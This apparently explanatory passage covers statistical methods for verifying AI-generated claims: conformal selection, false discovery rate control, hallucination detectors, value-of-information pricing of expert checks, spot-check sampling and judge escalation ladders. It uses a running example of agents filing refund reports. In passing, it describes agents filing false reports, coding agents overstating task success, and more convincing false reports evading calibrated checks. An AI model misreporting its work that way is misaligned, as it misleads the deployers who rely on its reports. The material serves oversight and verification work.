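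They tested the method 500 times on trivia questions answered by two older models. It kept the average share of wrong answers among those it certified within each limit they tried. With a 5% limit, it certified about half of the correct answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which got up to a quarter of the questions wrong. It certified almost none from OPT-13B, which got about half wrong. The researchers also tried simply asking the model how likely its answer was to be correct and, for a 5% limit, accepting answers rated at 95% or more. Because the model was overconfident, this accepted too many wrong answers, and it also accepted fewer of the correct ones.

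A few hundred labelled outputs were enough for the method to work fairly well. But the labels determine what counts as "acceptable". In a second experiment, on chest X-ray reports, a report was acceptable if at least 12 of 14 findings matched a radiologist's report. A certified report could therefore be wrong about two findings. The researchers recommend testing the method with human judgements instead.

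Later methods certify more outputs or handle harder cases. *COIN* (2025) kept significantly more correct answers than Conformal Alignment at the same limits, in tests that included five language models on two sets of questions. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to AI-assigned data labels. It kept the share of false labels below its targets while certifying a substantial proportion of the correct ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) accepts a model judge's verdicts when they are reliable enough and sends uncertain cases to a second kind of evaluation. It settled more cases than it would have by abstaining on the uncertain ones, and the observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

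*Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) shows that a deployer can't safely combine two certified lists to find tasks that meet both conditions. Suppose one list has 100 tasks whose tests supposedly pass, another has 100 that are supposedly live, and each has five errors. If only 20 tasks are on both lists, and the ten errors are on different tasks among those 20, half of the 20 fail to meet both conditions. A deployer who needs both conditions should test them together.

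### Claims that share a source

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works when the p-values are independent or positively related, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice. Positively related means roughly that if one p-value is low, the others tend to be low too. Sharing a calibration set creates this kind of dependence, so sharing alone doesn't invalidate the procedure. Claims from one run can depend on each other in more complicated ways. For example, two claims may contradict each other, so evidence for one counts against the other.

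The *Benjamini-Yekutieli* correction allows any kind of dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.9 for ten declarations and 9.8 for 10,000. In the example above, the first limit falls from 0.005 to 0.0017 and the fifth from 0.025 to 0.0085, so it flags one declaration instead of five.

The other option is *e-BH*, which uses e-values (the measures of evidence that remain valid under repeated checks) and allows any dependence between declarations. It sorts the e-values from highest to lowest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least *m* / (*k* × α), and rejects the declarations with the *k* highest e-values. For ten declarations at 5%, the threshold is 200 to reject one, 100 to reject two and 67 to reject three. With the company's check, a report with two more flags than passes has an e-value of 81. If three of the ten reports have an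 e-value of 81 and the rest are lower, e-BH rejects all three, but if only two do, it rejects neither.

Converting ordinary p-values to e-values loses a lot of evidence. With the usual conversion formula, even the lowest p-value in the example, 0.001, becomes an e-value of at most 53, so e-BH would flag none of the ten. The e-BH procedure is more useful when the company has run repeated checks and can multiply the likelihood ratios directly.

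When claims share a source, results can be very uneven even if the limit on the false discovery rate is valid. Suppose the company flags reports every day by comparing them with one payment log. On 19 days out of 20 every flag is correct, but on the other day the log is missing and every flag is wrong. The false discovery rate is 5%, but on any given day either none or all of the flags are wrong. The manager should confirm that each day's log is complete before acting on that day's flags.

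### Claims that arrive one at a time

The procedures above need all the p-values at once, but agents file reports throughout the day. An *online* procedure decides whether to flag each report as it arrives. The earliest well-known one, *alpha-investing*, starts with an allowance for error, uses some of it on each test, and adds to it after each flag.

*LORD* uses the same idea to set a p-value limit for each test. It keeps the sum of all the limits so far, divided by the number of flags, at or below the target rate. In a simple version with a 5% target, the company starts with 2.5% to divide among the tests. The first test gets half of this, the second gets a quarter, and so on. The first flag adds another 2.5% and every later flag adds 5%, which the company divides among the following tests in the same pattern. The first report therefore has a limit of 1.25%. If the company flags it, the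 second report's limit is 0.625% + 1.25%, or 1.875%.

The order of the reports can matter a lot. This version flags the first six of the ten p-values in the example if they arrive from lowest to highest, but none if they arrive from highest to lowest, because the limit has fallen to 0.00002 by the time the 0.001 appears. In practice, deployers would use up the budget more slowly, but a long run of true reports will still make any such procedure stricter.

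*SAFFRON* slows this decline by counting only tests with high p-values against the error limit. With a common setting, it counts tests with p-values above 50% double and ignores those below. False reports usually have low p-values, so few of them count, which makes SAFFRON most useful when many reports are false. The standard forms of LORD and SAFFRON both assume that the p-values are independent.

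*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) develops procedures that use the truth about earlier cases, once it becomes known, to improve these decisions. If a report turns out to be false, flagging it could not have been a false accusation, so testing it need not count against the budget. The company can also add newly settled reports to the calibration set, but it has to choose them carefully. True refund reports get settled faster than false ones, so a calibration set made up of early results would contain too few falsehoods, and the company would certify too many reports.

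*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) covers the case in which a deployer can withdraw an earlier acceptance. This suits a report the company has accepted provisionally, as long as nobody has yet taken an irreversible action based on it.

### Combining several detectors

A deployer may also run several tests on one declaration. If a declaration is flagged whenever any test flags it, four independent detectors with a 10% false-alarm rate each would together wrongly flag 34% of true declarations. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses multiple testing to bring this back down to 10%. The method limits the false-alarm rate for each declaration, not the share of mistakes among all the declarations it flags.

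The four detectors all have the model answer a question 20 times and measure how much the answers differ. The method compares each detector's score on the question with that detector's scores on 1,000 questions that the model reliably answers correctly, which gives four p-values. It then applies limits like those of Benjamini and Yekutieli. For a 10% false-alarm rate, it flags the question if the lowest p-value is below about 1.2%, the second lowest is below 2.4%, the third is below 3.6% or the highest is below 4.8%.

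Li and colleagues tested this on four open models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of detection rates across the four models, at a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Detector | CoQA (questions about a passage) | TriviaQA (trivia questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 40–73% | 30–57% |
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56–71% | 78–90% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61–68% | 85–89% |
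| All four combined | 57–71% | 82–91% |

Lexical similarity, which compares the wording of the answers, was the best detector for two models on CoQA and the worst for all four on TriviaQA. Combining the detectors protects a deployer who doesn't know which one will work. The spectral score alone did nearly as well as the combination on average and had a better worst case on both datasets, but a deployer could only have known this after testing it.

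The experiments don't test the method's theoretical guarantee, because the researchers chose the limits by experiment to reach a 10% false-alarm rate. Combining the four detectors also doesn't help if a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, because all four will rate that answer as reliable.

### False discoveries in automated behaviour search

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to look for patterns in how other models behave. An agent might report, for example, that a model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a Google DeepMind study by Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), measured how often such reports are wrong.

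The researchers set two tasks about text and three about images, such as finding when an image generator draws too many cats of one colour. Five search methods relied on the agent's own judgement. The simplest, self-report, asks the target model about its behaviour, while the "investigator agent" chooses its questions as it goes and keeps a research log. The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated the false discovery rate. Averaged over all the tasks, the rate ranged from roughly 40% to 100% across these five methods.

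Next, they kept half of the query budget for testing the patterns that each search had found, and applied e-BH with a 10% limit. This greatly reduced the false discovery rate but also lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. The averages for some of the methods are:

| Method | False discovery rate, text | Confirmed patterns per run, text | False discovery rate, images | Confirmed patterns per run, images |
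|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 93% | 1.0 | 67% | 3.6 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 4.0 | 53% | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 2% | 3.0 | 10% | 2.4 |
| DISCO | Under 1% | 7.1 | 1% | 6.9 |
| Separate limit for each pattern | 1% | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 |

DISCO is the researchers' own method. Ordinary e-BH has to fix the maximum number of patterns in advance, and the evidence it requires rises with that number. If the limit is 20 patterns but the agent tests only five, each one needs four times as much evidence as it would with a limit of five. DISCO uses the number the agent actually tested. This would normally be invalid, because the agent could decide how many patterns to test after seeing the results. In its standard form, DISCO therefore restricts what the agent sees when it picks the next pattern: the part that makes the choice gets only a rough category for the strength of the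 evidence so far. DISCO also stops testing a pattern once the evidence is very strong or after three rounds. Using the actual number still adds a small chance, about 3% on average, that the guarantee fails.

The rule in the last row, which sets a separate limit for each pattern, worked surprisingly well here even though it has no guarantee on the false discovery rate. This is probably because many of the patterns the agents proposed were real. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded the false discovery limit at every level tested, while DISCO stayed within it. A deployer who expects most of an agent's findings to be wrong therefore has more reason to use DISCO or e-BH.

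The guarantee also depends on the agent stating a pattern that someone can test. On the task about whether models draw too many right-handed people, self-report with e-BH had an estimated false discovery rate of 29%, above the 10% limit. Madras and colleagues suggest that some patterns may not have been precise enough to verify. They also warn that a pattern may hold only for the kind of prompt used to find it.

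### What the guarantee does not promise

A limit on the false discovery rate does not limit the chance that any particular declaration is wrong. If the company certifies reports under a 2% limit, it could include all 9,525 reports that score below 80, because only 1.8% of them are false. But 925 of these reports score between 60 and 79, and 14% of those are false. The list meets the limit only because the other 8,600 reports are safer. The company's costs justify accepting a report only if its chance of being false is below 9.1%, so certifying the 925 would cost $18,000 more than rejecting them. A manager deciding about one report should use the estimated probability for that report.

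The limit is also an average over both future reports and the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its own guarantee this way. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a list with more errors than the limit allows, and the excess will tend to recur if the company uses the same set every month.

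Finally, the guarantee fails if new declarations stop resembling the calibration set. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) states the same limitation for its own guarantees. If the company switches to an agent whose false reports are more convincing, so that 30% of them pass the check instead of 10%, the share of falsehoods among the reports that pass rises from 0.6% to 1.7%, above the 1% limit. The p-values would look normal because the company would still be comparing the new reports with old ones. To notice the change, it has to keep establishing the truth about a random sample of the reports it certifies.

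## Deciding whether an expert or physical check is worth its price

So far the company has paid its expert $15 to check a report whenever Chow's rule required it, assuming the expert is always right. But experts make mistakes, and a laboratory test or site visit can cost far more than $15, so the company needs a way to work out what a check is worth before paying for it.

### The value of information

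Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa developed the standard method around 1960. It compares the cost of deciding now with the average cost of deciding after the check:

value of a check = cost of the best action now − average cost of the best action once the result is known

If the check is perfect, the company never makes an error afterwards, so the second cost is zero. The *value of perfect information* is therefore the cost of the best action now, which is the smaller of *p* × C_miss and (1 − *p*) × C_accusation. For an imperfect check, the second cost is an average over the possible results:

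Σ (over results) P(result) × cost of the best action given that result

Rejecting a flagged report is the best action and costs $27 on average, so a perfect expert is worth $27. In a 1966 paper included in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Ronald Howard imagines buying a perfect answer from a clairvoyant. No real investigation of the same question can be worth more than $27, so the company can rule out a $50 investigation of an ordinary flagged report without asking how accurate it is.

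Now suppose the expert is right 95% of the time, whether the report is true or false. If the company follows the expert's verdict, the remaining errors cost:

- 32% × 5% × $400 = $6.43 for false reports that the expert calls true
- 68% × 5% × $40 = $1.36 for true reports that the expert calls false

The total is about $8, so the expert is worth $19. That is still more than the $15 fee, but an expert who was right less than 92% of the time would not be worth hiring.

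Accepting a report that passed the check costs the company about $2.30 on average, so even a perfect expert's review is worth only that much. A review by an expert who is right 95% of the time is worth 22 cents. The company should not send these reports to an expert who charges $15.

### Checks that can't change the decision

A check is worth nothing if the company would do the same thing whatever the result. This can happen even when the check is accurate and the company is very unsure about the report. The table gives the expert's value for each range of suspicion scores, assuming that the expert's mistakes don't depend on the score:

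| Score | Share that are false | Value of a perfect expert | Value of a 95% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 68% | $13 | $0 |
| 60–79 | 14% | $35 | $30 |
| 40–59 | 6% | $25 | $22 |
| 0–39 | 0.1% | $0.50 | $0 |

If the 95% expert says a report in the top row is true, the chance that it is false falls from 68% to 10%. That is still above the company's 9.1% threshold, so the company should reject the report. If the expert says a report in the bottom row is false, the chance that it is false rises only to about 2%, so the company should still accept it.

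In an example from Howard's paper, the usefulness of an answer matters more than how much uncertainty it removes. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much. Knowing that bid lets the company control whether it wins the contract, while knowing its costs only helps it avoid an unprofitable one.

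In the example, knowing both numbers is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The same can happen with experts. For a report that scores 80 or more, one 95% expert is worth nothing, but two who make their mistakes independently are worth about $11 together, because the company can accept the report if both say it is true. At $15 each, they would still cost too much. But a company that values checks one at a time could overlook a cheaper pair that is worth buying.

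These figures treat every dollar as equally important, which is reasonable when the sums are small. When a loss could ruin the company, the calculation has to include the company's attitude to risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two ways of doing this. One, which follows Raiffa and Schlaifer, measures the increase in expected utility. The other, which follows Howard, measures the most the decision-maker should pay for the answer, and is easier to compare with the price of the check.

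### Laboratory tests, site visits and sensors

The same formula works for physical checks, but their price is harder to calculate.

Much of the cost of an expert or physical check is often fixed. If a visit to a warehouse costs $600 plus $5 for each report checked there, and settling a flagged report is worth $27, the visit is far too expensive for one report but worthwhile for 28 from the same warehouse. If waiting five days for the visit also costs the company $2 per report per day, the company needs 50 reports to break even.

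Laboratory checks can be hard to set up. The *Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology*, which reported its findings in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50, from 23 papers. None of the original descriptions contained enough detail to design a repeat without asking the authors for more. A deployer who wants to replicate an AI system's laboratory result should therefore ask for the full protocol before estimating the price. Even an accurate replication is worth nothing for an irreversible decision if it finishes after the company has made that decision.

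Some checks use up what they test. If only one blood sample remains, running a weak test on it rules out a better test later, so anyone deciding whether to run the weak test should count the value of the better one as a loss. The same goes for cutting open a part to inspect a weld, which also destroys the part.

A fixed cost can be easier to justify if the answer will remain useful. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, prices a check on whether a system's compressed record of past events keeps everything it needs for its task. In the simplest case, the record is equally likely to be adequate or not, and a perfect check is worth

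number of periods × loss per period from being wrong × chance of guessing wrong without the check

The same reasoning could apply to a visit that establishes whether a payment log is complete. If a wrong assumption about the log costs $50 a day for 30 days, and existing records would let the company guess correctly 90% of the time, the visit is worth up to $150.

### Measurements that test only part of a claim

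A physical measurement can be very precise and still cover only part of a statement. For example, suppose an agent reports that it has repaired a warehouse's cooling system and switched its alarm back on. An independent thermometer can show that the warehouse is cold, but the alarm may still be off.

This can make an error-free sensor surprisingly useless. Imagine that a sensor never gives a false alarm but can expose only some of the ways in which a flagged report might be false:

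| Share of false reports the sensor can expose | Chance that a flagged report is false after a normal reading | Value of the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | $0 |
| 80% | 8.7% | $1 |
| 95% | 2.3% | $21 |
| 100% | 0% | $27 |

The company already plans to reject flagged reports, so the sensor helps only if a normal reading would lead the company to accept one. For that, the sensor must catch at least 79% of the false reports.

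However, the company would accept a report that scores between 40 and 59 without a check. A sensor that exposes half the false reports in this range keeps the company from accepting them, so it is worth $12.50. A partial check is therefore most useful for claims that the company would accept without it.

People may also interpret the same measurements differently. A paper by three oil-industry researchers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in Howard and Matheson's collection discusses the 1969 sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope. Humble and Atlantic Richfield both bid on 55 tracts. Although oil companies had much the same seismic surveys and well records, Humble's bids ranged from 3% of Atlantic Richfield's to about 17 times as much. Bids depend on more than estimates of the oil, but a general difference in outlook, such as caution about future prices, would have moved all of one company's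 bids in the same direction. The surveys clearly left a lot uncertain. A deployer who pays for a physical measurement should measure the accuracy of the final verdict, including the interpretation, rather than rely on the instrument's specifications.

### Spot checks on long reports

A long report may contain more claims than a reviewer can check. The reviewer can check a random few, but if those are all correct, they still have to decide what that shows about the rest.

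Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call the answer the *predictive value of a pass*, the probability that the whole report is sound given that every checked claim was. Their model has two kinds of report. A clean one has no false or unsupported claims, and a bad one has *f* of them among its *n* claims. The reviewer checks *b* claims at random and never makes a mistake. The chance that a bad report passes is

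q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(*n*, *b*) is again the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*. If *c* is the chance that the report is clean before anyone checks it, Bayes' rule gives

predictive value of a pass = c / (c + (1 − c) × q)

Suppose a report makes 100 claims and is equally likely to contain no errors or five. If it contains five, ten random checks will miss them all 58% of the time. Finding all ten checked claims correct therefore raises the chance that the report has no errors only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.58), or 63%. Raising it to 90% would take 35 checks, all finding correct claims.

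Longer reports make the problem worse. Bańka and Chudziak illustrate this with bad reports that contain two errors and a reviewer who checks five claims. Half of all reports are clean:

| Claims in the report | Bad reports that pass | All reports that pass | Passing reports that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% |

The share of reports that pass rises from 61% to 94%, which would look like an improvement in quality, but the reports contain just as many errors as before. The extra true claims make those errors harder to find. To keep the predictive value at 80%, the reviewer would need to check five claims in the short report and 40 in the long one. If the number of errors grows with the report's length, so that a fifth of the claims in every bad report are false, the predictive value falls much less, from 82% to 76%.

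The figures in the table come from an experiment that assembled artificial reports from FEVEROUS, a public set of claims that people had already labelled. Bańka and Chudziak used those labels as the reviewer's verdicts and sampled claims at random, as the model assumes, so the close match with the formula mostly confirms the arithmetic. The experiment didn't measure how many errors real AI reports contain or how well people find them. The reviewer's mistakes matter a lot. An expert who is right about 95% of claims and checks ten in each report would wrongly flag at least one claim in 40% of error-free reports.

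The predictive value also doesn't show whether the spot checks were worth doing. This depends on what the reader would have done without them. The next table uses the 100-claim report with a perfect reviewer, and applies the fictional company's costs to the report as a whole:

| Claims checked | Value if half of such reports are bad | Value if one in 20 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | $8 |
| 37 | $1 | $18 |
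| 50 | $14 | $19 |
| 100 | $20 | $20 |

If half the reports are bad, the company would reject them all if it had no checks. Ten clean spot checks still leave a 37% chance that a report is bad, so the company should still reject it, and the checks waste money. It takes 37 clean checks to bring the chance below 9.1%. If only one report in 20 is bad, the company would accept them all if it had no checks, so ten spot checks are useful because finding an error stops it from accepting a bad report.

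A reviewer who knows where errors tend to occur can do much better than random sampling. If all five errors in a bad report were among 20 claims the reviewer could identify in advance, ten random checks within those 20 would raise the chance that a passing report is clean to 98%. For coding agents, a reviewer could reasonably start with claims that a task succeeded, since Yang and colleagues found that most admitted errors overstated success. But a pass would then provide very little evidence about the other 80 claims. A deployer can also ask for shorter reports, or require the agent to list separately the few claims the decision depends on.

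### Spending a fixed review budget

Experts are often fully booked, so the company can't buy every check that is worth more than its fee. When that happens, it should rank the possible checks by value per hour of expert time and work down the list until the hours run out.

Suppose the 95% expert takes 15 minutes to review an ordinary report. The company also has 20 reports from agents that moved a client's data to a new system. These reports score between 60 and 79, and each takes four hours to review. Both kinds of error cost ten times as much as usual in these reports.

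| Kind of report | Value of the expert's verdict | Time | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, score 60–79 | $30 | 15 minutes | $121 |
| Ordinary, score 40–59 | $22 | 15 minutes | $88 |
| Data move, score 60–79 | $302 | 4 hours | $75 |
| Ordinary, any other score | $0 | 15 minutes | $0 |

With 100 hours available, the company should review 400 ordinary reports from the first row, which saves about $12,100. If it ranked reports by the value of each verdict, it would review all 20 data moves first and have 20 hours left for ordinary reports, saving about $8,400. If it started with the most suspicious reports, as reviewers might naturally do, it would spend all 100 hours on reports that score 80 or more. This would save nothing, because the company should reject those reports whatever the expert says.

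The ranking also shows the real price of the expert's time. An hour costs $60 in fees, but using it for something else means giving up $121 worth of review. When the budget is this tight, a review has to be worth about $30, twice its fee, to make the list. All three kinds of report with a positive value would justify paying for more hours at $60, if the company could find them.

When one review takes up a large part of the budget, the company may do better with a combination of reviews that doesn't strictly follow the ranking. For instance, a four-hour review can't fit if only two hours are left.

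### Why some checks must be random

If the company ranked reports by suspicion score, the expert would never see one that scored below 40, and the company would not notice if those reports became less reliable. It therefore has to reserve some of the expert's time for randomly chosen reports that it would otherwise accept. Random checks may also discourage the agents from reporting falsely.

Suppose the company sets aside 20 of the 100 hours each month to examine 40 random reports that passed the check. These examinations take twice as long as usual because they have to be more accurate. An expert who is wrong 5% of the time would mistakenly call about two of 40 true reports false, which would hide the signal the company is looking for.

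The sample has a 2% chance of containing two or more false reports if the share of false reports among those that pass is still 0.6%, and a 92% chance if that share has risen to 10%. At 10%, missed falsehoods among the 8,600 reports that pass would cost $344,000 a month, compared with the usual $20,000. The 20 hours spent on random checks would otherwise have saved about $2,400, so the checks are a cheap way to detect a change that large. They would take much longer to reveal a small rise, such as from 0.6% to 1%.

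### When readers verify, trust or ignore

The company's problem also arises on the scale of a whole field, when AI systems produce work faster than people can check it. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models this for scientific papers. Each author has a reputation, which is the probability that one of their papers is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it unread, or verify it and use it only if it is correct. Using a correct result is worth V, using a wrong one does damage D, and verification costs *c*. The best choice is to

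- ignore the paper if the author's reputation is below *c* / V
- trust it if the reputation is at least 1 − *c* / D
- verify it if the reputation is in between

This is Chow's rule again, using the chance of being right instead of the chance of being wrong. If V is $40, D is $400 and verification costs $15, readers verify a paper when its author's papers are correct between 37.5% and 96% of the time.

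Kuhle also explains what sets the price of verification. When writing gets cheaper, more papers compete for readers' fixed amount of attention, so the price rises until readers want to verify only as many papers as they have time for. At $30, they verify authors with reputations between 75% and 92.5%, and at about $36 that range narrows to a single point, 91%. As writing becomes almost free, readers still verify the same number of papers, but those papers become a vanishing share of the total. Readers then trust everyone above 91% without checking and ignore everyone else, including newcomers whose work may be excellent.

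AI can reverse this outcome if it also makes checking easier. A wider range of authors will have their work checked if the attention needed for each check falls by a larger proportion than the effort needed to write. Tools for checking work may therefore help unknown authors more than tools for writing it.

Kuhle's paper has no new data on how readers behave, but it cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees judged the same manuscript with different author names. When the manuscript listed only its Nobel laureate author, 23% of referees recommended rejection. The share rose to 48% when it was anonymous and 65% when it listed only a junior co-author. Referees clearly rely on reputation, but the experiment doesn't test whether they rely on it more when writing becomes easier to produce.

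Reputations are also fixed in the model. If nobody checks established authors, nobody will notice when they start to rely on AI and make more mistakes. The company has the same problem with reports that score below 40. A journal could address it by sending a few random papers by established authors for full verification.

Readers might instead ask an AI system to summarise the literature. In Kuhle's model, a summary that reports the majority view of a large literature is reliable as long as enough papers reach their conclusions independently. If independent papers are right 80% of the time, the summary becomes unreliable once more than 37.5% of papers repeat the answer of a single AI system, because fewer than half of all papers are then right when that system is wrong. A summary takes less attention than reading the papers, but it can't replace the independent checking that made the literature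 reliable.

### Who pays for verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect verification to limit how much useful work AI agents can do, because computing power grows quickly and human expertise doesn't. They model the cost of verifying a task as

wage × time until the outcome is known / experience

A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Experienced people can often judge a result before the outcome is known, but they charge more. If an expert with twice the experience checks a result in half the time at three times the hourly wage, verification costs 50% more.

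The formula overstates what the company pays while an expert waits for a bank record, because the expert can work on something else in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues include the waiting time because someone remains responsible for any undetected error until the outcome is known. For the company's refund reports, the $2 daily cost of delay is a better estimate of the cost of waiting.

Their model also shows that companies may check too little when they are liable for only part of the harm. A deployer minimises its own costs by spending more on verification until the last dollar saves it one dollar of liability. For example, if another $1,000 of checking would prevent $3,000 of harm, a deployer liable for only 20% of the harm would save $600 and so would not pay for the checking, although it would if it were liable for all the harm. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability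 rules and insurance that make deployers bear more of the cost of unverified work.

The same conflict can occur inside a company, between the employer and the employee who does the checking. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can do a task personally, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker's gain from checking is

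chance the AI is wrong × chance of detecting the error × net benefit of redoing the task − cost of checking

In the paper's main example, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker, and 26 more to the employer. Some workers are so poor at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort. When such a worker hands over a task, the chance of success falls by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average. This worker will therefore do a task that takes 1.3 units of effort, but will hand over every task that takes 1.5 and check none of the AI's answers.

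A tiny difference in effort therefore abruptly changes the worker's behaviour. The employer loses 2.6 units from the lower success rate and recovers less than half a unit from the worker's reduced effort. The worker is acting rationally and may understand the AI's error rate perfectly, so a reminder to check carefully would probably not help. Huang and colleagues consider training workers to detect errors and changing what they gain or lose from the outcome, but warn that some interventions can backfire. For instance, some workers may stop checking when the AI system becomes more accurate, which can leave the employer worse off.

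## Building a ladder from cheap checks to costly ones

An *escalation ladder* arranges checks in order of cost. Every declaration gets the cheapest check, and only the cases that it leaves unsettled move up. The company already has a short ladder, because under the three-way rule it sends some of its scored reports to an expert. Building a longer one takes six decisions:

1. Choose the levels. For refund reports these might be a comparison with the payment log, a model judge and an expert.
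2. Define what each level may decide. If the log sometimes loses entries, the log comparison should be able to confirm a refund but not to reject one.
3. Set the triggers that move a case up, such as a score in the middle band, two records that conflict, an unusually large sum or an unfamiliar kind of task.
4. Decide what evidence to pass on. The next level needs the exact claim and the records found so far, but an earlier verdict could bias it. In the two-judge ladder of *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the stronger judge never sees what the first one decided.
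5. Limit the load at each level, and decide in advance what happens to the excess.
6. Name who decides last. Otherwise, cases that the top level can't settle will get whatever default the software happens to apply.

### The cost and accuracy of two levels

In a two-level ladder, the first level accepts, rejects or escalates each declaration, and the second level decides the escalated ones. The final error rates are

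miss rate = share of false declarations that level 1 accepts + share it escalates × level 2's miss rate

false-accusation rate = share of true declarations that level 1 rejects + share it escalates × level 2's false-alarm rate

The average cost per declaration is

price of level 1 + share of declarations escalated × price of level 2 + base rate × miss rate × C_miss + (1 − base rate) × false-accusation rate × C_accusation

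The next table applies these formulas to the company's 10,000 reports, using the $15 expert who is right 95% of the time. It leaves out the price of the first check, which is the same in every row.

| Ladder | Reports the expert sees | Missed falsehoods | False accusations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert: reject every flag | 0 | 50 (10%) | 950 (10%) | $58,000 |
| Expert reviews every flag | 1,400 | 73 (14.5%) | 48 (0.5%) | $51,900 |
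| Expert reviews scores of 40–79; higher scores rejected, lower ones accepted | 1,565 | 18 (3.7%) | 220 (2.3%) | $39,600 |
| Expert reviews everything | 10,000 | 25 (5%) | 475 (5%) | $179,000 |

In the second row, adding an expert increases the number of missed falsehoods from 50 to 73, because the expert mistakenly clears about 23 false reports that the check had correctly flagged. The other 50 are false reports that the check passed. Even a perfect expert would miss them, because only reports flagged at the first level of a ladder reach the upper levels.

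The third row does better because the first level accepts only ten false reports. A deployer who wants to miss fewer falsehoods should therefore examine what the first level accepts before paying for a better expert at the top.

These figures assume that the expert is as accurate on escalated reports as on others, but escalated reports may well be harder to judge. If the expert caught only 80% of the false reports among them, the third ladder would miss 43 falsehoods instead of 18. A deployer should measure the second level's error rates on cases that the first level has escalated.

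### Trust or Escalate

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for setting the triggers. Its judges are language models that read two AI-written answers and predict which one most people would prefer. The method sets a confidence threshold for each judge so that, in the cases the ladder decides, its verdicts match people's preferences at a rate the deployer has chosen.

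Such a ladder needs a good measure of confidence. When Jung and colleagues asked the judges for confidence ratings directly, the ratings were too high, so they *simulate annotators* instead. They show the judge five examples of one person's preferences and ask for its verdict on a new case, then repeat this with examples from four other people. The confidence is the average probability that the judge gives to the favoured answer across the five simulated people, so it is low when they disagree.

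They then set the threshold with several hundred cases that people have labelled. Starting from a very strict threshold, they calculate an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with people above it, and lower the threshold until the bound exceeds the limit. Here is an invented example with 500 labelled cases, a limit of 10% and bounds that hold with 90% confidence:

| Confidence threshold | Cases at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
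|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 8.6% |
| 0.85 | 180 | 14 | 7.8% | 11.0% |

The procedure stops at 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 10%, but the true rate could easily be higher. Because the procedure tests the thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it doesn't need a Bonferroni correction.

Cases below the confidence threshold go to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If a case also falls below the last judge's threshold, it stays undecided.

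The original experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long outdated. The researchers divided the data randomly 1,000 times, and the method was supposed to reach the target in at least 90% of these runs:

| Data | Target agreement | Runs that reached it | Cases decided | Share of decisions that needed GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% | 17.5% |

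GPT-4 never reached either target when it had to decide every case. The ladder cost about 40% less than GPT-4 with the same five prompts per case, but because it used five prompts, it still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. A version with one prompt per judge cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 once and decided nearly as many of the chatbot cases (60.9%) as the five-prompt ladder.

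The simulated people may also matter less than the method's name suggests. On one data set, the method reduced GPT-4's average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095, but the error still fell to 0.113 when the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with coin flips. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from asking several times with varied examples.

The method guarantees agreement with people, which suits questions of taste. It would be a poor way to find out whether tests pass, since someone can run them. Human reviewers may also struggle with the cases the ladder leaves undecided, because people agreed with each other less often on those (82%) than on the cases it decided (90%).

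### What later studies corrected

Jung and colleagues' method assumes that a judge makes fewer mistakes when it is more confident. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this assumption often fails. They repeated the test with newer open models, using four data sets and two ladders. With a target of 85% agreement, the original method met its promised 90% success rate in only two of the eight combinations. In the other six, the rate was between 37% and 74%.

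Jin and colleagues instead trained a small network to estimate confidence, using about 3,000 extra examples for each data set. This raised the success rate in all eight combinations, but six were still below 90%. A deployer who uses either method should test the promised agreement rate on labelled cases that were not used to set the thresholds.

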